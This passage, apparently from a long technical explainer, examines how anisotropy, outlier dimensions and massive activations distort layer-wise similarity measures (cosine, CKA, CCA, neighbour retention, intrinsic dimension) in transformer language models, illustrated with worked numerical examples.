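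Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't solve the problem. In GPT-2's layer 9, removing the three dimensions with the highest variance reduced r² to 0.002. In BERT's layer 11, removing one dimension reduced it only to 0.434. For RoBERTa and XLNet, the printed distance results match the cosine similarity results to the third decimal in every layer. This is probably a copying error, so the evidence on distance covers only GPT-2 and BERT.

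The outlier dimensions had unusual values mainly at full stops and at the first position of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were, while pairs of tokens elsewhere averaged 0.623. This fits Wang and Zhang's finding about the first words of sentences. So two occurrences of "cell" can look different just because one of them opens its sentence.

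### What remains without the outlier dimensions?

Timkey and van Schijndel found that a dimension's share of cosine similarity was a poor guide to its influence on the model's output. They set one dimension at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities of words changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and outlier dimensions often did affect the output more than ordinary ones.

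In GPT-2, the test could miss some of the ways a large coordinate matters to the model. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed dimensions through the learned factors of the normalisation step. Because GPT-2 is a Pre-LN model, this sets the coordinate to zero only in the normalised copy passed to the next step. The original value remains in the residual stream and still affects how strongly normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates.

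They also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five dimensions that contributed most to anisotropy. The average similarity between random tokens was then at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models. Self-similarity was high in all layers, including the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where occurrences of the same word had previously seemed no more alike than random tokens. Intra-sentence similarity rose steadily with depth. These results are strong evidence that the measure caused the apparent near-total loss of word identity in GPT-2's last layer. There could still be a smaller real decline, since a word's representations can differ more between contexts while remaining much closer to each other than to those of other words.

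Human similarity ratings give an independent check. In earlier measurements, cosine similarities in the final layers of these models hardly matched people's judgements of how similar two words are. Timkey and van Schijndel built one vector per word by averaging its hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, and compared 4,577 word pairs with ratings from four datasets. After standardisation, which rescales every dimension to the same spread, the later layers matched the ratings as well as the middle layers did, or better. The late layers still contained lexical meaning, but the outlier dimensions had hidden it. Because the vectors were averages, this result concerns a word's general meaning, and a layer could match the ratings without separating the prison sense of "cell" from the biological one.

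### Four corrections and their failures

A small example makes it easier to compare the corrections. Suppose a hidden state has four coordinates. The first depends only on position: it is 30 for a word near the start of a sentence and 10 for a word further on. The other three depend only on sense:

- prison sense, early in the sentence: (30, 1, 1, −1)
- prison sense, late: (10, 1, 1, −1)
- biological sense, early: (30, −1, −1, 1)
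- biological sense, late: (10, −1, −1, 1)

Three of the four coordinates separate the senses perfectly, but the early prison vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to both the late prison vector and the early biological vector. The table shows how each correction changes these two comparisons when the four vectors are the whole sample.

| Correction | Same sense, different position | Different sense, same position |
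|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean subtraction | −0.94 | 0.94 |
| Standardisation | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Removal of the top component | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Mean subtraction subtracts the sample's average vector, here (20, 0, 0, 0), from every hidden state. The first coordinate becomes 10 or −10, which is still ten times the size of the others, so the score now depends mainly on position, and uses with the same sense score lower than uses with different senses. Timkey and van Schijndel saw the same kind of failure in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions have exceptionally high variance. In most other layers, mean subtraction helped substantially. For vectors of equal length, it turns an average similarity s into roughly (s − b)/(1 − b), so high-variance dimensions may also account for part of the 0.67 ratio for GPT-2's last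 layer.

Standardisation also starts by subtracting the mean, but then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example the deviations are 10, 1, 1 and 1, so the early prison vector becomes (1, 1, 1, −1) and position counts no more than any other coordinate. Standardisation was the most reliable of the four methods when tested against the human ratings, improving the results everywhere except in BERT's early layers. However, it gives a coordinate that holds mostly noise the same weight as a useful one. It also works on one coordinate at a time, so it can't remove a large shared direction spread over hundreds of them.

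The third method, all-but-the-top, can remove such a direction. It subtracts the mean, finds the principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) and deletes the first few. In the example, the top component is position, so deleting it leaves only sense. Deleting the second component as well would leave nothing, because that component is the difference between the senses. The usual rule is to delete one component per hundred dimensions, or seven for these models. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this rule worked poorly in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Deleting only one component gave better results for RoBERTa, but removing any number of components did little to help in GPT-2's last layer.

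Rank correlation needs no sample of other tokens. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector and correlates the ranks, so a value of 30 in a vector of four coordinates counts only as the largest of the four. This improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardisation did. An outlier dimension still takes the top or bottom rank in every vector, and noise can change the order of two coordinates as easily as a meaningful difference can.

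For the first three methods, the choice of sample matters as much as the choice of method. Measuring self-similarity requires a mean taken from a broad sample of tokens. If the mean comes from only the word's own n occurrences, the centred vectors add up to zero, so their average pairwise similarity must be −1/(n − 1) when they have equal lengths. This is why the six pairs in the example, which come from four vectors, average −1/3 after standardisation. Centring on one word's occurrences can show how they group, but not how alike they are. The correction also has to be recalculated at every layer, because the outlier dimensions differ between layers and between models.

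### Massive activations in newer models

In many newer models, the largest values in the hidden states occur at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) defined a massive activation as a single value in a hidden state that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four per input, always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2.

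An outlier dimension has large values across many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single extreme value in one dimension at one token. Sun and colleagues used an established threshold to identify 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them contained the massive activations. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) includes a table of the terms, in which "outlier" sometimes refers to a whole dimension and sometimes to a single extreme value.

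*Model Internal Sleuthing*, which also trained probes on 25 models, measured what extreme values do to effective dimension, the number of principal components needed to account for a given share of the variance. These are the numbers for 90%:

| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
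| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the effective dimension falls to 1 in the middle layers. The largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000 in these layers, while those in Llama-3-8B rise only to between 30 and 40, and only near the end of the network.

A few tokens are enough to cause such a collapse. Suppose one dimension of Qwen2.5-1.5B has the value 8,000 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the rest, and each of the other 1,535 dimensions has a variance of 1. The variance of the first dimension is 0.01 × 0.99 × 8,000², or about 634,000, while the variances of the others add up to 1,535. One component then accounts for 99.8% of the variance, even though 99 tokens in a hundred are as varied as before. So an effective dimension of about 1 isn't evidence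 that the representations of most tokens lie along a line.

The contrast between Qwen2.5 and Llama probably also depends on which tokens the sample contained. *Model Internal Sleuthing* used the hidden states of nouns, verbs and adjectives, so its sample never includes the special start token that Llama 3's tokenizer puts before the text. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no such token by default, so a target word that opens a sentence is the first token, and its hidden state can contain the massive activation.

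Measurements that include the start token support this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a collapse in Llama 3 8B as well, together with a start-token vector hundreds of times as long as those of other tokens. They also proved that one very long vector forces a collapse. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors, and α a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the others line up with it. The best single direction accounts for at least this share of the total squared length:

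(M + αR) / (M + R)

The proof resembles the one for the bound on MEV. The best direction must capture at least as much as the direction of the long vector, which captures all of M and a fraction α of R. If one vector has length 1,000 and nineteen others have length 10, M is 1,000,000 and R is 1,900, so the share is at least 99.8% even when α is 0.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing the output of the first layer's feed-forward part at the start token of Llama 3 8B. The token's vector then stayed no more than twice as long as the others. The entropy score they use, which is low when one direction dominates, remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They interpret the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses its representations. The theorem and the intervention show that the start token produces the low score, but finding out whether the ordinary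 words are compressed too requires a calculation that leaves this token out.

Massive activations affect some measures more than others. Average cosine similarity ignores length and gives every pair the same weight, so one extreme token in a hundred changes it little. Principal components, MEV and Euclidean distances all depend on length, so the same token can dominate them. It also distorts standardisation. In the Qwen2.5 example, the extreme token raises the standard deviation of its dimension to about 800, which makes the differences between the other 99 tokens in that dimension very small, while its own standardised value is still about 10. It is better to leave such tokens out before calculating anything.

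Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set each activation to its average over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs these activations, but their values are nearly constant and contain almost no information about the text. A large drop in accuracy after zeroing a dimension may therefore mean only that the model depends on a constant.

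According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these values arise when a few early feed-forward blocks greatly amplify any token vector that lines up with a particular direction, and they persist because later layers only add to the residual stream. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger to one coordinate of the input to such a block, whose position is fixed in each model. When that coordinate's value is extreme enough, the block's output contains massive activations.

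Massive activations can affect comparisons between occurrences of a word. In Qwen3-4B, which has no start token, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the hidden state of the token with the massive activation points in the same direction for different inputs and stays stable across the middle layers. If "cell" happens to be that token, its vector in those layers reveals very little about cells. Function words need particular care because Sun and colleagues found massive activations at some occurrences of "and" and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B, mostly early in a long text. The occurrences of "of" in such a model would fall into two very different groups, so their self-similarity would be low for a reason unrelated to meaning.

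### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

An early explanation was that the training task causes anisotropy. In each prediction, training lowers the scores of all the words that didn't occur, so it keeps pushing the embeddings of rare words in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argued that this effect can't be the whole cause. They tested models that read and predict characters or bytes, which have no rare words in their vocabulary, and found them at least as anisotropic as ordinary language models. Almost all the speech and vision transformers they tested were also anisotropic in some layers, while most convolutional networks, an older image-processing design that doesn't use attention, were not.

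They then looked for a cause in attention. When they added a growing common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, attention became sharper, with more of its weight on fewer tokens. As attention sharpened in a BERT model saved at many points during training, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared line, in the same direction in some heads and in opposite directions in others. They propose that training favours sharp attention, and that a common drift of the vectors is one way of getting it. The evidence for the last step is a correlation within one training run, and they couldn't repeat the analysis for speech or images because no saved checkpoints were available.

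In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia models, which are ordinary decoders, have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training optimises the models' final normalisation step for isotropy. This counterexample refutes the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic. Godey and colleagues had already found an exception, a vision transformer called MiT with isotropic representations. Both cases are consistent with their weaker claim that self-attention makes anisotropy likely.

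The two sides may also be looking at different layers or using different definitions of isotropy. Pythia-6.9B needs 1,925 components to explain 90% of the variance in its last layer but only one in the middle, so the conclusion for this model depends on the layer. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) calls a set of vectors isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction. Suppose half of all tokens lie near (100, 0) and half near (−100, 0). Their average cosine similarity is close to 0, so they are isotropic by Ethayarajh's measure, but not by this definition, because nearly all their variance lies along one axis.

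It is unclear whether a model would be better without anisotropy. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* found that making representations less isotropic during training improved results on most tasks, and *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (2022) found no consistent benefit from methods that make them more isotropic. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suggest that concentration along a few directions may usefully reduce the dimension of representations. They found that the main directions in a model's activations receive an unusually large share of the training updates, which could explain how this concentration develops.

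Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) also showed, in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, that isotropy conflicts mathematically with the presence of groups. If the prison and biological occurrences of "cell" form two tight groups, the vectors vary more along the line between the groups than in other directions. A correction that forced the variance to be equal in all directions would shrink that extra variation. Standardisation is milder because it equalises the variance of the coordinates but leaves the correlations between them, so groups that differ in many coordinates at once can remain distinct.

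## How much does each layer change a token's vector?

The simplest way to measure a layer's effect on a token is to compare the token's hidden states before and after the layer. The cosine similarity between them is usually high. Wang and Kuo (2020), in *SBERT-WK*, computed it for the words in 8,628 pairs of sentences from captions, news and forums. In the 12-layer versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the similarity between neighbouring layers was above 0.9 in the middle of the network and lower near the beginning and end. Csordás and colleagues found similarities often close to 1 in Llama 3.1 70B.

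Most current models add each layer's output to the existing vector. This keeps the vectors before and after the layer similar almost regardless of what the layer adds, so high similarity doesn't show that a layer does very little.

### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Let h be the hidden state before a layer and u the vector that the layer adds, its update. If u is at right angles to h:

cos(h, h + u) = |h| / √(|h|² + |u|²)

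An update of length 3 gives a cosine of 0.958 if h has length 10, and 0.99955 if h has length 100. The layer may have added the same information in both cases.

If a layer's update u is shorter than the hidden state h it is added to, the cosine similarity between h and h + u is at least √(1 − (|u|/|h|)²), whatever the direction of u. For an update 30% as long as the hidden state, this minimum is 0.954, so the update's direction makes little difference to the cosine.

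Csordás and colleagues attribute the high similarities to anisotropy. Anisotropy may well contribute, because a large component that all tokens share raises the similarity if it persists from one layer to the next. But by the formula, a short update to a long vector is enough by itself to produce high similarity, even in a model where different tokens' vectors point in unrelated directions.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a vector of length 10 receives twelve updates of length 3, each at right angles to everything before it. Neighbouring vectors all have a similarity of at least 0.958, but the first and last have a similarity of only 0.69. In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Gemma3-1B, using 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring hidden states were very similar, but the differences accumulated over longer stretches of layers.

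They also fed information from layer 11 of this model back into layer 4. Without this feedback, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 30.8. Perplexity fell to 29.7 with the whole layer-11 state and to 29.2 with only the difference between the two layers, but rose to 31.1 with the layer-4 state. So the useful information was what the layers in between had added.

Wang and Kuo also asked whether some words change more than others. For each word that occurred more than 50 times, they calculated the variance of the 12 similarities between neighbouring layers of BERT. Words found in fewer texts tended to have a higher variance (rank correlation 0.32), and Wang and Kuo concluded that informative words change more.

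However, the variance measures how unevenly a word's change is spread over the layers, not how much the word changes. A word that every layer changed drastically but equally would have a variance of 0. The groups of words are also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. BERT's low-variance group includes "have" and "to", but also "cat", "dog" and "woman".

### Vector length and the size of each update

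Cosine similarity depends so much on the length of the hidden state that the length is worth measuring too. Csordás and colleagues explain why hidden states get longer across the layers of Pre-LN models. Each attention or feed-forward step receives a normalised input, so before training all the steps produce outputs of about the same length, while the residual stream they are added to keeps getting longer. After k additions of equal length at right angles to one another, the stream is √k times as long as a single addition. After 10 steps, the next addition is therefore 32% as long as the stream, and after 80 steps it is 11% as long. A model could compensate by learning larger weights in its later layers, but most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights.

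To measure a layer's relative contribution, they divided the length of its update by the length of the hidden state it received. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. Relative contributions were fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle (especially for attention), and rose again in the last few layers. The √k argument predicts a smooth decline, so training must have produced the sharp drop. The 8B and 405B versions behaved similarly.

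In the Qwen 3 models, the later layers' contributions shrank less, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers contributed less than the late ones. The drop is therefore not a general property of decoders. A layer that contributes little can still matter. When Csordás and colleagues skipped late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the model's prediction of the next token changed substantially.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) describe the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as accelerating, which seems to contradict these results. They measured the raw length of each update for the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The updates grew longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model, but the cosine similarity between successive states also rose.

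Later layers can make larger updates yet change the vector's direction less if the hidden state grows faster than the updates. Suppose the hidden state's length goes from 10 to 100 while the length of the updates goes from 3 to 10. For an update at right angles to the hidden state, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the update rises from 0.958 to 0.995. The later update is larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the hidden state's length. The relative measure usually makes more sense in a Pre-LN model, because the next step receives the normalised vector and so responds to changes in direction.

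Relative contribution also has a limitation, because it measures the size of an update but not its direction. If a layer adds (5, 0) to (10, 0), its relative contribution is 50%, but the vector's direction stays the same and so does the next step's normalised input. Csordás and colleagues therefore also measured the cosine between each update and the hidden state it was added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near 0 in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and largely negative for the rest of the first half, then turned positive around the middle. They interpret negative values as erasing existing features and positive values as strengthening them.

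This interpretation needs some care, as they acknowledge. Suppose a layer adds (−2, 4) to a token's vector of (10, 0). The cosine between the update and the vector is −0.45, which suggests erasure. The layer has removed a fifth of the old component, but it has also written a new component twice as large as the part it removed.

### The jump at the last layer

The final normalisation of a Pre-LN model can greatly change a vector's direction. Suppose the hidden state is (10, 1, 1) and the normalisation has learned to scale the three coordinates by 0.1, 1 and 1. The result points along (1, 1, 1), whose cosine with (10, 1, 1) is 0.69. If the last layer's output were measured after this step, the layer would appear to have changed the vector more than any other layer, even if it had added nothing. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*,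 left the last layer out of most of their plots because the normalisation alters it so drastically. It is better to measure the last layer's output before the final normalisation, so that the layer can stay in the comparison.

Some late changes are real, though. The final normalisation can't explain the rise that Csordás and colleagues found in the last few Llama layers, because they measured the updates themselves. Wang and Kuo's models are Post-LN and have no extra normalisation at the end, but their similarities also fell in the last few layers. The fall was largest in SBERT, a version of BERT with further training on pairs of sentences, and smallest in RoBERTa, which has no sentence-level training task. Wang and Kuo suggest that sentence-level training causes the late change. The order of the models fits this explanation, but the models also differ in other ways.

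### Comparing all the tokens at once

Other measures compare how the whole set of tokens is arranged at two layers. Let X be a table of n tokens' vectors at one layer, with one row per token, one column per coordinate, and each column's mean subtracted. Let Y be the same for the other layer.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With p columns in each table, this gives p correlations, and the usual score is their average:

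CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

The score ignores any reversible linear change to a layer, including rotation and stretching. A later layer could undo such a change, which is a reason to ignore it. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that any measure with this property is useless when there are at least as many coordinates as tokens. With 500 occurrences of "cell" and BERT's 768 coordinates, almost any two layers would have a perfect score, and so would two tables of random numbers. Adding tokens reduces the problem only gradually. For unrelated random tables, the average squared correlation is about the number of coordinates divided by the number of tokens, so 1,536 occurrences would still give about 0.5.

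Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), one of two common variants, first reduces each layer to the principal components that account for a fixed share of its variance. This removes noise, but it can also remove almost everything else. In the middle layers of GPT-2, where a single component accounts for 90% of the variance, SVCCA may compare little more than the effect of a few extreme tokens.

Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, keeps all the correlations but gives them different weights:

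PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's columns, with one entry per token, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. A correlation gets more weight if its weighted sum is closely related to many of the layer's original coordinates. These weights come from X alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead calculates the dot product of every pair of tokens at one layer, does the same at the other layer, and takes the cosine similarity of the two resulting tables. For the linear version, this simplifies to:

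CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but unlike CCA it responds when a layer stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should respond to this, because the relative sizes of directions are consistent between trained networks and determine the distances between examples. In their tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, while earlier measures failed to. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) applies linear CKA to 11 points inside every layer.

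*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compares the layers of ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet on newspaper text, using SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA. Neighbouring layers were the most similar, and layers at the same relative depth in BERT-base and BERT-large also resembled each other. But the layers within GPT-2 and within XLNet were also highly similar under CKA when the models had random, untrained weights. High similarity between neighbouring layers is therefore evidence of something the model has learned only if it differs from the similarity in an untrained copy.

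### When CKA fails

CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. The four vectors for "cell" from the comparison of corrections for anisotropy illustrate this. After mean subtraction, the position coordinate is 10 or −10, and each of the three sense coordinates is 1 or −1. If the next layer sets all the sense coordinates to zero, CKA between the two layers is 0.9996, although the difference between the senses is gone. CKA is only 0.34 if the next layer instead just divides the position coordinate by ten, which loses no information. CCA, applied to the directions in which these vectors vary, would give a perfect score in this second case.

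This happens in real networks too. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022) cites earlier experiments in which removing low-variance components clearly reduced probe accuracy but had little effect on CKA.

They also proved that a single token can ruin the score. Take two identical copies of a layer with n tokens and move one token x further and further away in one copy. CKA between the copies then approaches:

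1/(n − 1) × (|x|² / average squared length) × √D

D is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components. It estimates how many directions the vectors use. With 10,000 tokens, a D of 100 and a typical length for the moved token's original vector, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.001, although the other 9,999 vectors have not changed.

Massive activations make one token's vector much longer than the others, so CKA between the states before and after the step that creates them can be close to 0 even if the other tokens hardly change. Between two middle layers, the same token dominates both sets of states, so CKA can be close to 1 even if the other tokens change a lot. For example, if one token's vector has length 1,000 at both layers and 999 others have length 10 and point in unrelated directions, CKA stays above 0.999 even if all 999 are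 completely rearranged.

A block of very similar middle layers in a CKA plot may therefore come from the start token alone. Davari and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a few dominant data points caused such blocks in large networks. Even without such points, CKA doesn't identify which features two representations share, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes.

### Subspaces and nearest neighbours

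In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) measured change between layers in several ways, using 31 models and the texts of 30 benchmark tasks. Twenty-five were embedders, models trained to turn a text into one vector for search or comparison. Thirteen of these were encoders and twelve were decoders. The other six were base models, ordinary decoders without this extra training.

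One of their measures asks whether the main directions of variation change. They found the number of principal components, r, that account for 95% of the variance at the last layer, and then took the top r components at every layer. These components span a subspace, such as a plane within a three-dimensional space. The r principal angles θ₁ to θᵣ between two subspaces describe how far one is tilted relative to the other, and the distance is:

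d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θᵣ²)

Two planes that share a line but are otherwise at right angles have principal angles of 0 and π/2, which gives a distance of 1.57. If a layer rotated all the vectors out of one plane and into another, this distance would reflect the change, but CKA would stay at 1 because rotations don't affect it. The distance doesn't depend on how the tokens are arranged within the subspace, so a layer could shuffle them completely without changing it.

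The distances are hard to compare between models because the largest possible value, √r × π/2, depends on r. The maximum is 2.7 with three components and 15.7 with 100. Jiang and colleagues report an average distance between neighbouring layers of 2.2 for GPT-2 and 14.5 for Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-2's last layer concentrates its variance in very few directions, so its r may be too small to allow a large distance, and the gap may not reflect a large difference in behaviour. Differences in r could also explain part of one of their main results, that embedders with a larger distance between the first and last subspaces tended to score better on the benchmark tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.64.

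Neighbour retention measures how far a text's nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer to the next. For up to 500 texts per task, Jiang and colleagues found each text's 20 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity at each layer. For each pair of successive layers, they divided the number of neighbours found at both layers by the number found at either. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the two layers have 25 different neighbours between them, so the score is 15/25, or 0.6.

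To see whether neighbours become more stable with depth, they subtracted the average score in the first third of the layers from the average in the last third:

| Type of model | Number of models | Late minus early retention | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders | 13 | +0.015 | −0.196 to +0.174 |
| Decoder embedders | 12 | +0.144 | +0.058 to +0.191 |
| Base models | 6 | +0.121 | includes −0.014 (GPT-2) and +0.202 (Llama-3.2-1B) |

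A rise from 0.5 to 0.644 would mean keeping about 16 of the 20 neighbours instead of 13. Jiang and colleagues conclude that neighbourhoods become more stable towards the later layers in decoders but not in encoders.

The figures for individual models make this less convincing. The encoder average is close to 0 because large positive and negative values cancel out. BGE-large and E5-large-v2 are both built on BERT-large, but their trends are +0.172 and −0.095. Since they share an architecture, the difference probably comes from their later training. Eight of the twelve decoder embedders are built on the same model, Mistral-7B. They average +0.181, compared with +0.071 for the other four. The results support a positive trend in most of the decoders, but its size depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

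A more basic limitation for studying words is that Jiang and colleagues combined the hidden states of each text into a single vector before measuring anything. Their retention scores therefore describe whether similar texts stay close together, and the vector for "cell" could change completely between layers without affecting the scores much. The formula would work equally well for single words, by taking several hundred occurrences of "cell" and checking whether each keeps the same 20 neighbours from layer to layer.

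Neighbour retention can also exaggerate change. When many vectors are almost equally close, a tiny movement can replace the twentieth neighbour with the twenty-first. Occurrences with the prison sense could stay completely separate from those with the biological sense even if each one's nearest neighbours within the group changed at every layer.

### Can these measures identify layers to remove?

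If a layer changes very little by some measure, removing it should do little harm. Jiang and colleagues tested this on five models and three tasks, without retraining the models. They never removed the first three or last three layers. Under one rule, they removed the layers where the subspace moved and changed course least; under another, those with the highest neighbour retention; and under a third, those where the texts already fell into groups much like those at the last layer. The table gives the average percentage change in task score for different shares of the removable layers.

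| Rule | 5% removed | 10% removed | 15% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −4.8 | −4.1 | −5.9 | −12.1 |
| Little subspace movement | −2.1 | −8.8 | −19.6 | −21.3 |
| High neighbour retention | −9.5 | −14.9 | −15.1 | −15.5 |
| Groups like the last layer's | −5.1 | −7.0 | −2.4 | −6.1 |

Choosing which layers to remove by neighbour retention was worse on average than choosing at random, whatever share of layers was removed. Subspace movement was useful only when very few layers were removed. The grouping rule did best when 15% or 20% of layers were removed, and it had the smallest median loss at every share.

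These averages are noisy because they come from only 15 combinations of model and task. For example, removing 15% of the layers by the grouping rule apparently did less harm than removing 5%. But the poor result for neighbour retention makes sense, because a layer can leave every text's neighbours unchanged and still add something that later layers need.

### Does intrinsic dimension rise and fall?

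Researchers also describe a layer by its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the positions of its vectors locally. For example, points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire bends through three-dimensional space. Many studies have estimated this number at each layer and found that it typically rises in the early layers and falls later. Researchers have interpreted the peak as a phase in which the network forms abstractions.

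The usual estimators rely on distances to nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, a point's neighbours all tend to be at nearly the same distance. If T₁ and T₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the simplest estimate at one point is:

dimension = 1 / ln(T₂/T₁)

Distances of 1 and 1.1 give an estimate of 10.5, and distances of 1 and 1.02 give about 50. In practice, the estimators combine the ratios for many points.

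Schulte and Rügamer argue that the resulting curves can't show the true intrinsic dimension. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, which means there is a limit to how much they can stretch the distance between two inputs. The two proved that such a function can't increase the intrinsic dimension; for example, it can't spread a line out into a sheet. The true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, but the estimates rise.

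This argument has a gap when the vectors come from a single position in each text, as they did in Schulte and Rügamer's own language-model experiments, which used the last token. The theorem limits the dimension of all the tokens' vectors taken together, but the dimension at one position can rise as attention brings in variation from other tokens.

A second argument does cover this case. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible texts and therefore only countably many possible hidden states. A countable set of points has an intrinsic dimension of exactly 0, so the hidden states have dimension 0 at every layer. This settles the mathematical question, but a defender of the estimates could reply that they were meant only to describe how the points look at the spacing found in a sample, where separate points can resemble a continuous surface.

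The more useful part of the paper examines why the estimates rise. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia texts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved closer to 1. The vectors also grew longer, but this alone can't explain the rise, because doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios unchanged.

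New variation in many directions would raise the estimate. Suppose a layer adds an unrelated component to each vector, so that every squared distance grows by 3. Distances of 1 and 1.1 become 2 and 2.05, and the estimate rises from 10.5 to 39. This agrees with their finding that the estimated dimension followed almost the same curve as an entropy score for how widely the variance is spread. Schulte and Rügamer recommend interpreting the dimension curves in these terms.

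For a single word, a rising curve may mean that context is separating the word's occurrences in more and more directions. The curve doesn't show whether those directions correspond to word sense, topic or position.

The table lists what each measure can detect and the main ways it can mislead.

| Measure | Detects | Misses or is misled by |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between neighbouring layers | change in one token's direction | small updates to long vectors; changes that accumulate over many layers; final normalisation |
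| Relative length of the update | how much a layer adds to one token | whether the addition changes the direction |
| Cosine between update and hidden state | strengthening or weakening of what is already there | new content added at the same time |
| CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA | linear relationships between two layers across many tokens | too few tokens; for SVCCA, anything in the discarded components |
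| Linear CKA | change in the overall arrangement of tokens | changes in low-variance directions; a single extreme token |
| Subspace distance | change in the main directions of variation | rearrangement within the subspace; differences in r between models |
| Neighbour retention | local rearrangement | movement of whole groups; trivial swaps among equally close neighbours |
| Estimated intrinsic dimension | how evenly spaced a point's neighbours are | the true dimension; what the variation represents |

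## Which properties of a word can be read from each layer?

Probes directly test which properties of a word can be read from its vector at each layer. The size of a layer's change to the vector doesn't show which properties are affected, because a layer could change almost the whole vector and still leave plural nouns easy to tell from singular ones.

### One probe per layer

To study tense, for example, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through a model without changing its weights, saves each verb's hidden state at every layer, and labels each verb as past or present. The researcher then trains a separate probe for each layer, starting at layer 0, to predict tense from that layer's vectors, tests each probe on examples left out of its training, and plots accuracy against depth.

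A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score per label, and picks the label with the highest score. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani find the matrix by ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

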